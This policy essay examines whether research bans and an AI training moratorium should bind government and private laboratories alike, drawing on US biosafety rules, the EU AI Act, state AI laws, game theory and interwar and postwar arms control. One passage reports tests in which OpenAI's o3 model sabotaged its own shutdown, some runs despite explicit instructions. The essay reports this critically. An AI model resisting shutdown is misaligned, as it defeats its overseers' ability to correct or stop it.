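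The BWC Working Group had 60 days of meetings over four years and had used 50 before its ninth session, which opened in Geneva on 17 August 2026 under a Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes the agenda. Delegates spent much of the week in small informal groups and adopted only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Officials circulated a seventh revision of the draft final report on 27 August, with one session left before the group's December deadline.

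The United States has shown some renewed interest in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to do so with an AI verification system. He did not explain how the system would distinguish a vaccine project from a weapons project, or whether it would have access to American military laboratories.

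## Rules that cover only public or only private laboratories

The Biological Weapons Convention applies to every laboratory in a member state, but American rules on risky biology mostly apply to laboratories that take federal money. Several AI laws instead bind companies and leave out armies or intelligence agencies. Governments can adopt either kind of rule faster than a general ban, but both kinds leave some laboratories free to continue.

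### Genetic engineering and the power of grants

Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different organisms. In 1974 American scientists called for a voluntary pause on some of it because they feared creating new germs by accident. On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, replaced the pause with guidelines that set four levels of laboratory containment, banned some experiments and normally limited cultures to 10 litres.

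NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants. A university that broke them could lose its funding, and compliance with the current version is still a "term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026). This penalty did not apply to companies without NIH grants, such as Genentech, which opened the year the guidelines were issued.

Congress considered bills in 1977 that would have bound every laboratory, but passed none. Companies generally promised to follow the NIH guidelines anyway. In 1980 NIH added a formal voluntary scheme that let companies register their safety committees and seek approval without revealing trade secrets. Eli Lilly, for example, asked to grow insulin-making bacteria in volumes far above 10 litres. The companies had good reason to co-operate, since an accident or an open refusal might have revived the bills. But NIH had no inspectors in their laboratories, so the evidence that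 they complied comes largely from the companies themselves.

In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines compulsory for all recombinant DNA work in the city, including work at Harvard, MIT and any company that opened there.

NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. The draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover many more biological hazards, including ordinary disease-causing microbes. It would bind NIH's own scientists and any institution that receives NIH money, even on projects NIH doesn't fund. A company with no NIH money would still be exempt. NIH asked the public how to encourage such institutions to comply voluntarily, much the same problem it faced fifty years ago.

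### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a microbe in ways that can make it more harmful or help it spread. Virologists use it to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, and critics fear that an altered strain will escape. On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments of this type on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It asked scientists with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily, so a foundation or a company could still lawfully pay for the same experiments. The pause affected 21 National Institutes of Health projects, but the agency later let ten of them continue. A new review process replaced the pause in December 2017.

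A separate policy on research that others could misuse (Federal Register, 2014) also applied to institutions that received federal funding. Officials rewrote these rules in 2024 and planned to apply the new version from 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025.

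The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) treated research with and without federal funding differently. It required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and write a new policy within 120 days. It gave officials 180 days to develop a strategy "to govern, limit, and track" such research done without federal funds, and to propose legislation where the government lacked the necessary powers.

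The part about federal money took effect quickly. On 18 June 2025 NIH told funded institutions to review their projects by the end of that month, as Elliott (2025) recounts. The full policy came more than ten months late, in the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist a vaccine, if serious harm to society could follow. The effect depends on who does the work and who pays:

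| Who does the dangerous research | Who pays | What the July 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency or contractor-operated laboratory | Federal government | The work must stop |
| University or company with other federal life-science money | Federal government | The work must stop |
| University or company with other federal life-science money | Private donor or the institution itself | The institution must report the work every year and is "strongly encouraged" to prevent it |
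| Company with no federal life-science money | The company | The company is "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight |

Unusually, the government has written a stricter rule for its own laboratories than for private ones. The policy expressly covers scientists at government-owned, contractor-operated sites, "whether or not federally employed", whereas many of the AI proposals leave it unclear whether contractors are covered. It has no stated exemption for defence work, although a project that only might produce one of the seven outcomes can get a faster review if it is critical to national security.

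Grant conditions may reach a little further than the table suggests. The 2025 order requires anyone with a federal life-science grant or contract to certify that they do not "operate, participate in, or fund" dangerous gain-of-function research "or other life-science research in foreign countries" that meets certain conditions. A university running a privately funded gain-of-function project at home could truthfully sign if "in foreign countries" applies to both kinds of research, but not if it applies only to the second. Under either reading, an institution that certifies falsely can lose its federal funds for up to five years and may face a claim for defrauding the government, as Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns.

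Little has followed for purely private research. The deadline for the strategy and the legislative proposal passed in November 2025. According to a footnote in the July 2026 policy, stopping all such research by American entities would require a statute, and the policy leaves further steps to a working group. The law firm Jones Day (2026) still described the matter that way on 17 November. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the policy's effective date. Projects that might be dangerous remain paused at NIH until it sets its own requirements, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

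Rules for suppliers can also reach private laboratories. The 2025 order called for checks on purchases of synthetic DNA, including those by privately funded buyers. *Science* has since reported new American rules on ordering it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Requiring sellers to check every customer would cover companies that have never had a grant, and so would a similar requirement for chip sellers under an AI moratorium.

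The funding ban does not cover research done purely on computers unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. A federal laboratory may therefore train a model that designs a more contagious virus, but may not use federal money to make the virus. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments that combine AI and biology.

### The European Union's defence exclusion

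The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and regulates many others. It has no general exemption for the state. Its definition of a provider includes public authorities, and several of its bans mainly concern the police. However, Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and this exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities".

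A private arms company gets the same exclusion from the EU's AI Act as an army laboratory. If a German firm builds a system that picks out tanks in drone footage and sells it only to armies, the Act does not apply. If the firm also sells the system to a border police force, the system loses the exclusion because its purpose is no longer exclusively military. According to the Act's preamble, a military system also comes under the Act if someone later uses it for civilian work or policing, even temporarily.

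Article 2(3) also does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever body they assign the work to. An intelligence agency can therefore hire a contractor without bringing the project under the Act.

The military exclusion is less clear for large general-purpose models, because it mentions AI "systems" but not models. Developers of these models have separate duties under the Act, and extra ones if a model is presumed to pose systemic risks because its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A company that offers the same model to the public and a defence ministry must still meet these duties. A model that a ministry orders solely for intelligence work would probably be outside the Act, since the member states keep their powers over national security.

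The Act is also a weak model for a moratorium because most of its duties begin when a developer puts a product on the market or into service. It excludes much of the research and testing before then, at both public and private sites. A training ban that copied these clauses would not cover the training it was meant to stop.

The penalties also differ by owner. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined.

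### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 3 sets stricter rules for public bodies than for companies. Each party must apply the convention to AI work by its public authorities and by private actors "acting on their behalf". For other private activity, a party must only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's aims. It may apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. A government must therefore apply the convention to its health ministry and the ministry's contractors, but can decide how far to bind a company that trains a chatbot.

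Three further clauses take out much of what a moratorium would need to cover:

- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- Matters of national defence are outside the convention altogether.
- Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

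Under the first clause, a government could choose to apply the convention to its intelligence service, but under the second, no party has any duty concerning an army's AI. The research clause applies whoever owns the model, so an unreleased model at a company, a university or a weapons laboratory would normally be outside the convention, however large its training run.

The treaty comes into force after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. None of the signatories had ratified it by mid-2025. The European Commission intends to carry out the convention through the AI Act, so its effect inside the European Union would depend on that act, which also has a military exclusion.

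### State laws in America

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires AI developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The law defines a "frontier developer" as a "person" who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

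Universities fall outside this law because their computers are too small. Princeton's planned 300 H100 chips, for example, would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The revenue test would not exempt Stanford or the University of California, which both have revenues far above $500 million. A university that rented enough computing power could become a frontier developer.

SB 53 does not list government agencies among the persons it covers. California's courts are reluctant to read general words like "person" as covering public bodies if this would interfere with those bodies' governmental powers. In 2006 the state's Supreme Court held that school districts were not "persons" who could be sued under California's False Claims Act. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, clearly excluded government agencies by defining a person as one of various private bodies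 or "any other nongovernmental organization".

A state could do little about federal laboratories, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal government without Congress's consent. Contractors have less protection, since a state can usually apply a general law to them. But in *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that singled out contract workers at Hanford, a federal nuclear site. California could probably require the contractor at a weapons laboratory to publish the same kind of safety plan as OpenAI, unless this conflicted with federal law, including secrecy rules.

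SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The law requires a company to plan for the possibility that criminals will use its model to make a weapon, but not to assess what the Pentagon might lawfully do with the same model.

New York's RAISE Act treats universities more explicitly. The text that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It excluded accredited colleges and universities "to the extent" that they were doing academic research, so a university that trained a model commercially would not qualify for the exclusion. If a developer transferred all its rights in a model to a company, that company would take over the developer's duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments, including a revenue test,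 that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Both laws concern safety plans and incident reports. Neither would stop a company from training a superintelligence, so a government laboratory outside them avoids only paperwork and penalties.

### The data-centre bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, comes closer to a ban that applies regardless of ownership. Under the Act, construction or upgrading of AI data centres "may not commence or proceed" until Congress passes laws on safety, jobs and the environment and expressly ends the moratorium. The clause doesn't specify who is barred, so nobody has to decide whether a federal agency is a "person".

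The bill counts a site as a data centre if it develops or runs AI models at scale, or if it has more than 20 megawatts of power and either liquid cooling or the ability to deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack. It has no exemption for government, contractor or university sites. El Capitan, a supercomputer at the contractor-run Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, uses about 30 megawatts and is liquid-cooled, so it would appear to meet the second test even if it never ran an AI model. The laboratory could keep using it but not upgrade it.

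Other clauses fit public laboratories badly. The future laws would have to ensure that no data centre receives a government subsidy, and the Energy Secretary's quarterly reports would have to include a certificate that each site has used none. A national laboratory runs on federal money, so it could hardly certify this. The Secretary would also verify compliance through subpoenas and inspections, but the Energy Department owns many of the largest public machines, and the bill appoints nobody else to check the department. It also sets no fine or prison term for anyone.

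A construction ban would not stop developers from training larger models in existing data centres. It would mainly limit how fast total capacity grows. To keep companies from building abroad instead, the bill would forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

In PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either house. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026) announced a House version on 24 June. Both versions lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders plans to revive his separate ban on superintelligence in the next Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

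### Does the work move?

A rule that covers only public or only private laboratories could fail if the forbidden work moved to the laboratories it doesn't cover. There is good historical evidence that this can happen, but only one of the cases below includes a careful measurement of it.

In 1978 several teams were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. The NIH guidelines required Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard to use the highest level of containment for its human genes, so the group took the experiment to Porton Down, the British defence site. Genentech and its partners in California were exempt from that requirement because they assembled the gene chemically, and they succeeded first. The rule changed where one team worked and favoured a method it did not restrict, but the teams still pursued the same goal.

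In vitro fertilisation shows a longer-lasting effect. Federal funding for research on it became effectively impossible in 1980, when the ethics board that had to approve each project lapsed. Private clinics used their patients' fees to develop the treatment, and the first American baby conceived this way was born in 1981. By not funding the clinics, the government had given up its usual means of control, which was to attach conditions to grants.

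The best measurement of such a rule's effect comes from research on human embryonic stem cells. In August 2001 George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed, while private funding for new lines remained legal. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern compared American publications with the number they would have expected without the policy. American output fell 35 to 40 per cent short of that number, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, which gave scientists there another source of money.

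The stem cell policy therefore slowed the field for only a few years. The study counted publications, so it would have missed secret work at companies. The field also depended heavily on public money at first. Leading AI companies already pay for their own training, so a funding ban would probably slow them far less.

No comparable measurement exists for the gain-of-function pause of 2014 to 2017. The 2026 policy may provide some data, because it requires institutions with federal life-science money to report their privately funded projects each year. Laboratories without such money do not have to report, and a scientist who wanted to avoid the rule would be most likely to go to one of them.

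Moving AI work into government would be easier in some ways than moving virus research into a company. A biologist needs a high-containment laboratory, which takes years to build, but an AI team could keep its rented chips and sign a contract with a defence ministry. A law with an exclusion like the European one would then exempt the team. No measured evidence yet shows that AI developers have done this, and current laws give them little reason to, because those laws require reports and tests but don't ban training. A moratorium would give them a much stronger reason.

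### The case for a partial rule

Speed is the best argument for rules that cover only one kind of laboratory. Forty-four days after Trump's order, NIH told the institutions it funds to review their work, while the plan for private research was still unfinished more than a year after its deadline. If a dangerous AI training method appeared next month, a president could order every federal laboratory to stop using it within days. If the government waited for a statute that covered all laboratories, they could all keep using the method in the meantime.

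Some lawmakers have no authority over some government laboratories. American states cannot regulate federal laboratories, and the European Union's founding treaties leave national security to its member states. California can still reduce the risk from the companies in its territory, several of which lead the field, and it makes sense to do so even though the state cannot also regulate federal laboratories such as Los Alamos.

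A third argument is that government agencies already have overseers. Legislators control their budgets, inspectors general investigate them, and a minister can order a laboratory to stop. Companies lack this oversight, so they have a greater need for a law.

Each argument has limits. The need to act quickly justifies a temporary gap, but the gap in the American rules on genetic engineering has lasted fifty years. California has the excuse that it lacks legal authority, but Congress could bind both federal agencies and companies. The existing overseers mostly check whether an agency has spent its money properly and obeyed the law. If the law permits a dangerous training run, they have no clear reason to object, and few of them would know about it if the project were classified.

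Critics of partial research bans also point out the harm to the people they cover. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the July policy would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities instead. The harm is harder to justify if a private laboratory can run the same experiment with less supervision.

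Which side a government covers first should depend on where the work is done. Public money pays for much of the research on dangerous viruses, so the funding ban covers much of it. Most frontier AI training is private, so a rule for federal laboratories alone would cover very little of it. A government could widen such a rule by making compliance a condition of its AI contracts, as NIH does with grants. For example, a clause in the Pentagon's agreements with AI firms could cover all of a firm's training, including its commercial work. But a firm that earned most of its money elsewhere could decline the contract.

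A rule for companies alone would cover most frontier training today, but less of it as governments build their own capacity. If Congress could pass only a private ban at first, it could pair the ban with a presidential order that stopped the same work in federal laboratories. A later president could revoke the order, perhaps in secret. Congress could guard against this by requiring the president to certify every few months that the order still applied, and by letting the private ban lapse without that certification. Companies would then have a strong interest in finding out whether the government was complying, but a lapse would also free everyone to resume the dangerous work. A safer clause would extend the ban to federal agencies after a fixed period, such as a year.

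## Why governments exempt their own laboratories

Governments that restrict a dangerous technology often let their own laboratories keep working on it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not restrict the weapons laboratories of five states, and the European Union's AI Act excludes military systems. Officials have several motives for such exemptions, all of which would arise again in talks on an AI moratorium.

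### The motives

Officials most readily cite defence. Armies make nerve agents to test gas masks, and an engineer who protects a power grid may want to know what a hostile AI could do to it. But a defence agency could study attacks with existing models, most of which the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave in use. It would need an exemption only to study systems more capable than any lawful one. Nobody would face an attack from such a system unless someone had broken the ban or the ban had ended.

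The defence argument for an exemption is largely that governments need insurance in case a rival cheats or the treaty collapses. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on four conditions, which President Kennedy accepted: an active programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better detection of foreign tests. An AI treaty could allow similar readiness without any forbidden training if governments kept their engineers on the payroll and their chips switched off under seal. Rivals would still worry about how quickly a government could resume training.

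Secrecy is a weaker reason for an exemption than it first appears, because managed access can protect secrets without allowing any banned work. Officials may still prefer a full exemption so that they don't have to negotiate the limits of an inspection. Paragraph 14, the nuclear submarine clause, for example, removes the fuel from safeguards entirely.

Defence agencies also influence the negotiators. They own the laboratories, employ many of the experts whom diplomats consult, and can tell legislators that a treaty is unsafe. The Joint Chiefs' conditions show how much a government may have to concede to win their support. In its 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon already treats delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. But agencies sometimes favour more openness. In March 1935, according to the U.S. Department of State's *List of Papers*, the US Navy Department favoured giving other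 countries advance notice of new warships.

Some governments have the opposite motive, to protect their companies. A country whose firms lead the field would lose exports, tax revenue and military suppliers if a ban stopped those firms' work. It may therefore accept strict rules for state laboratories but resist them for private ones. The United States has both motives, since its companies lead AI development and its armed forces depend on them.

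### A two-state game

A simple game shows why two governments might both keep exempt laboratories even though both would be better off without them. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better. The first number in each pair is state A's outcome.

| | B keeps no exempt laboratory | B keeps one |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps no exempt laboratory | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A keeps one | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

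If state B keeps no exempt laboratory, state A gets 4 by keeping one and 3 by not keeping one. If B keeps one, A gets 2 by keeping one and 1 by not keeping one. A therefore gains 1 by exempting itself whatever B does, and the same is true of B. But each exemption lowers the other state's payoff by 2, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by keeping no exempt laboratories. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

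Suppose the treaty forbids exempt laboratories. A secret laboratory is detected with probability *d*, and detection brings a penalty *P*. The expected gain from cheating is 1 − *dP*, so a government does better by complying when *dP* is greater than 1. The chance of detection must therefore exceed 25 per cent if the penalty is 4, or 50 per cent if it is 2.

Great powers can rarely fine each other, so the main penalty for cheating may be the end of the treaty. Suppose the table describes one year, and discovery would lead both states to keep exempt laboratories from then on. The cheating state would get 2 instead of 3 in every later year. If it had expected the treaty to last ten more years, it would lose 10, and any chance of detection above 10 per cent would outweigh the gain of 1 from a year of cheating. If it had expected only one more year, it would lose 1, and even certain detection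 would only cancel the gain. Governments that expect a treaty to fail therefore have more reason to cheat, which makes failure more likely.

The danger of a laboratory can also discourage a state from keeping it. If there is no penalty, but the laboratory has a probability *c* of causing a disaster that does harm *L* to its own state, the expected gain becomes 1 − *cL*, and restraint is the better choice when *cL* is greater than 1. If *L* is 50, a 1 per cent chance of disaster reduces the gain by only 0.5, so the state keeps its laboratory. A 10 per cent chance reduces it by 5, so the state is better off without the laboratory even if its rival has one.

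Part of the dispute over exemptions is whether the danger depends on who runs the laboratory. A government that puts the risk at 1 per cent for its own scientists and 10 per cent for everyone else will want to ban the others and exempt itself. But if nobody knows how to control the technology and the risk is 10 per cent in any laboratory, it should want no exemptions, even for its own laboratories.

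When the game includes both a penalty and a disaster, restraint is the better choice if *dP* + *cL* is greater than 1, so moderate detection and moderate danger may be enough together. However, nobody can measure *c* for a superintelligence. The calculation also leaves out the harm a disaster would do to the other state, so a government that considered only its own losses would take too many risks. And the officials who gain a budget from the laboratory may not be the ones who would suffer from a disaster.

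### The case for a government project

Supporters of a single government project can argue that it would make a disaster less likely. Much of the material for this argument is in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which considers what would happen if the US government took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea.

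Security is the project's clearest advantage. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's parameters. Whoever obtains the model could then use it carelessly, even if the company had trained it with care.

A single project could also stop more easily than a company with competitors. In her design, both technical staff and leaders could order an emergency pause, and the project would need a positive argument for safety before each new stage. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block new training runs. Staff would report on the models at regular intervals, after each set increase in computation, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the system that carries intelligence alerts to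 the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

To support the project, the president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial supplies, to take over most of the computing power needed for frontier training. This could effectively ban private frontier work while exempting the government's own. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether the president could use the Act this extensively without Congress or the courts.

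But most of these safeguards do not depend on government ownership. A law could give a company the same board, reporting rules and pause procedures, and the government could help protect it from spies. Government ownership also would not solve the scientific problem of controlling AI. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that uncontrolled AI could be extremely dangerous "regardless of whether it is built in the US or elsewhere". She also expects a government project to aim at reaching AGI before America's adversaries do, which would give the project's leaders a strong reason not to use their power to pause.

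The safeguards would make an exemption less dangerous if they worked, but a rival government could not easily tell whether they did. It would see a secret national programme and probably start its own. An international laboratory such as MAGIC might avoid that reaction.

### The case against AI arms control

Some critics reject any treaty, and with it any limit on government laboratories. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an agreement to slow the United States down and then break it. In their view, American courts and officials would enforce the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent their enforcement in China.

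They think the chance of detection is high in the United States and low in China. Suppose that in the game the penalty for being caught is 4 for both, and the chance of detection is 50 per cent in the United States and 10 per cent in China. Cheating would then leave the United States worse off by 1 on average and China better off by 0.6. If each followed its own interest, only China would cheat, and the United States would get 1, the worst payoff in the table. If each side openly exempted a laboratory, the United States would get 2.

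Dodge and Hochberg also believe that inspectors could not verify a limit, because the same model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help to design a protein without any change in the equipment. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They add that past treaties restricted what the United States could learn about the weapons concerned, while countries that cheated kept learning. They propose instead developing AI as fast as possible and denying China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise.

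Dodge and Hochberg's best argument is the one about unequal enforcement, and a treaty that relied on each country's own courts could not overcome it. Their argument about verification is less convincing against a training ban, because inspectors would measure the computation used to train a model, not judge its purpose. Dodge and Hochberg deny that inspectors could measure this, but their own policy requires the United States to know where advanced chips are and who uses them. They can fairly reply that people evade present controls. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted chips, and Chinese buyers have sought access through the cloud. But such evasion would also make their own policy harder to carry out.

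The Versailles example also supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. By their account, other governments knew about the German violations but lacked the will to act. Better inspectors would not have helped, because the violations were already known and the penalty was close to zero.

The article's evidence on AI fits poorly with its advice to hurry. It cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in seven when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The article discloses that an Anthropic model largely wrote the section containing these figures and the argument about verification. The shutdown tests were contrived and prove little about a real laboratory. But if models do come to resist control, a country that builds them quickly will be the first to face the danger.

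### The case for no exemptions

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who wrote the 2023 treaty text, urged governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot. If an army's model could escape human control as easily as a company's, exempting armies would preserve the danger the ban was meant to remove. It would also give every rival a reason to demand the same exemption.

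A ban without exemptions is also easier to verify. If each party may have one exempt laboratory, a rival that detects a large training run must find out whether the exempt laboratory is conducting it before concluding that the ban was broken.

Defenders of exemptions can reply that a complete ban might last forever, because scientists may need advanced models to do the safety research that would end it. This argument supports a supervised exception for named experiments, which could be open to universities as well as armies. The argument from insurance supports keeping staff and sealed chips in reserve. Neither argument justifies letting a government train whatever it likes in secret, but together they make it hard to win support for a ban with no exceptions.

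### State arsenals at the League of Nations

Between the world wars, governments argued for more than a decade over whether the same rules should apply to public and private arms factories. The Covenant of the League of Nations had described private arms manufacture as "open to grave objections", but included no similar objection to state arsenals. In 1921 a League commission accused arms firms of bribing officials, spreading false reports about foreign armaments and playing countries off against each other.

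The League's Council appointed a special commission in December 1926 to draft a convention on the private manufacture of arms, the foreign secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1930). The United States was willing to see figures published for both private and government factories, but was not expected to accept international control of arms made on its soil (*Qualified Support*, Evening Post, 1927). The commission could not agree on a single text the following year (Hansard, 1928). It produced a draft in 1929, but the draft had to wait for a general disarmament treaty.

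The League of Nations' *Progress Report to the General Commission* (1933) describes a disagreement among governments over who should make arms. Denmark, France, Poland and Spain wanted to abolish private arms manufacture and leave the work to states. They argued that private firms needed international tension to keep up demand, and that state ownership would separate military from civilian production more clearly. Turkey wanted international ownership of every arms factory, with each centre making only some kinds of weapon so that no country could arm itself alone. Persia would give up private manufacture only if state factories came under international ownership too.

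Belgium, Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States defended private arms firms. They argued that replacing these firms with state factories would be expensive, and that firms with civilian business could adjust more easily when orders rose or fell. They also pointed to the law of neutrality, which barred a neutral country's government, but not its private firms, from supplying a country at war. Without private firms, countries that imported their weapons might build up large stocks in peacetime.

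These arguments were consistent with a wish to protect national industry, but they were not merely excuses. Under the abolitionists' plan, only states could have made weapons, which would have been the largest possible exemption for governments. The boundary between public and private was also disputed. One proposed definition counted work that a private firm did on a government's orders as state manufacture, so a firm could have left the private category by accepting a government order.

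In July 1934 a committee adopted an American-inspired draft based on "complete equality of treatment" for private and state arms manufacture. The text is in the League of Nations' *Note by the President of the Conference* (1934). Each government would have licensed its private manufacturers, listed its own arsenals, and reported the orders both received. International inspectors would have visited both, but could not have examined manufacturing processes, trade secrets or company finances. The French delegate, Aubert, blamed the failure of earlier texts partly on their unequal treatment of private factories and government establishments.

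Equal rules had wide formal support. By late March 1935, fourteen states backed the American draft, according to the U.S. Department of State. But a Japanese consul general had objected to both equal treatment and on-site inspections. Britain also opposed the inspections and would accept them only as part of a general treaty limiting arms. Its position fits a concern about inspectors better than a wish to favour state arsenals, because the British delegate had earlier spoken warmly of the 1934 draft.

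The committee adopted its report in April 1935 and postponed the second reading, which never took place. Germany had announced its rearmament a month earlier, so unequal treatment was not the only obstacle. The League later settled for recommending that each country supervise its own arms industry.

### Law No. 25 in occupied Germany

The Allies imposed equal rules on German laboratories after the Second World War. The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union governed the country through the Control Council, which issued *Law No. 25 Control of Scientific Research* in April 1946. The law dissolved all technical military organisations. It also banned applied research that was wholly or primarily military, and applied research on listed subjects, including nuclear physics and aerodynamics.

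The law did not distinguish between public and private owners. The Control Council (1946) defined a research establishment to include any university, technical college, institute, industrial company or other agency with a research unit. The person in charge was responsible for obeying the law. A court could close the establishment, confiscate its property and punish individuals, in serious cases with death.

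A Control Council provision required all research and technical staff to register with the occupation authorities. Senior Nazis had to leave, but past work on weapons was not by itself a reason for dismissal. A register of people could also help enforce a ban on AI research.

The CIA's *Research Establishments* catalogues the applications for permission to operate and the reports that German laboratories in the American zone submitted from 1946 to 1948. These records show that the permit system functioned, but not how much banned work it stopped. When the three Western powers handed most of West Germany's government back to Germans in 1949, they kept their authority over disarmament, "including related fields of scientific research" (Federal Register, 1949).

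Law No. 25 treated German laboratories equally because the Germans had no government that could exempt its own laboratories. The occupiers did not apply the law to themselves, and they used the same expertise that they prohibited in German institutes. The US Army had already brought Wernher von Braun and other German rocket engineers to America, and in October 1946 the Soviet Union moved more than 2,000 German specialists east to work on aircraft, rockets and other projects.

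### Iraq after the Gulf War

In April 1991, after a coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Under Resolution 687, the formal ceasefire would begin once Iraq officially accepted the terms. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and promise not to acquire or develop nuclear weapons or related research facilities. The Council asked the IAEA to inspect Iraq's nuclear capabilities at once and to destroy, remove or render harmless whatever was forbidden (Klement, 1997).

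Iraq hid equipment and kept inspectors away from some of it. The UN Security Council responded in August with Resolution 707, which required Iraq to stop "all nuclear activities of any kind", except the use of isotopes in medicine, agriculture and industry. The halt would last until the Council decided that Iraq had fully complied. Government hospitals and private clinics could both use isotopes, while army laboratories and universities had to stop work on reactors.

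Resolution 707 was a moratorium in the strict sense, because it would end once Iraq met a stated condition. Outsiders decided whether Iraq had met it, and Iraq could not exempt a project by calling it defensive. Iraq's nuclear programme belonged almost entirely to the state, so a rule for private laboratories alone would have achieved very little.

The resolutions did end the programme. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons work after 1991. But ending it took years of intrusive inspections, severe economic sanctions and repeated threats of force. Neither resolution restricted the laboratories of the Council's own nuclear-armed members.

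### Do equal bans need outsiders?

The cases of Germany and Iraq suggest that outsiders are more willing to ban work in a government's laboratories than the government itself is. Danzig, a self-governing city under League of Nations protection, is a smaller example. Its constitution forbade arms manufacture, and the city could not amend it without the consent of the League's Council.

An outside power may impose a rule that favours the state over private firms if that suits its purpose. The 1919 peace treaty with Austria restricted the manufacture of arms to a single factory, which the Austrian state had to own and control. The victors allowed this factory because they wanted Austria to have a small army rather than none, and they expected one state factory to be easier to watch than many private ones.

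Countries that were not defeated in war have also accepted bans that apply equally to their governments and private companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States and Russia destroyed their declared stockpiles and forbade their companies to make chemical weapons. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases and weapons tests on the continent. Any of its consultative parties may send observers at any time to any station there, and most stations belong to governments.

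Governments had little to gain from exempting themselves from the bans on chemical weapons and on military bases in Antarctica. Nuclear-armed states had less need of nerve gas, and nobody had an important Antarctic base to lose. The Biological Weapons Convention is more troubling, because its terms applied equally to every government, yet the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme. A voluntary equal ban can therefore fail when one party still thinks the weapon is valuable.

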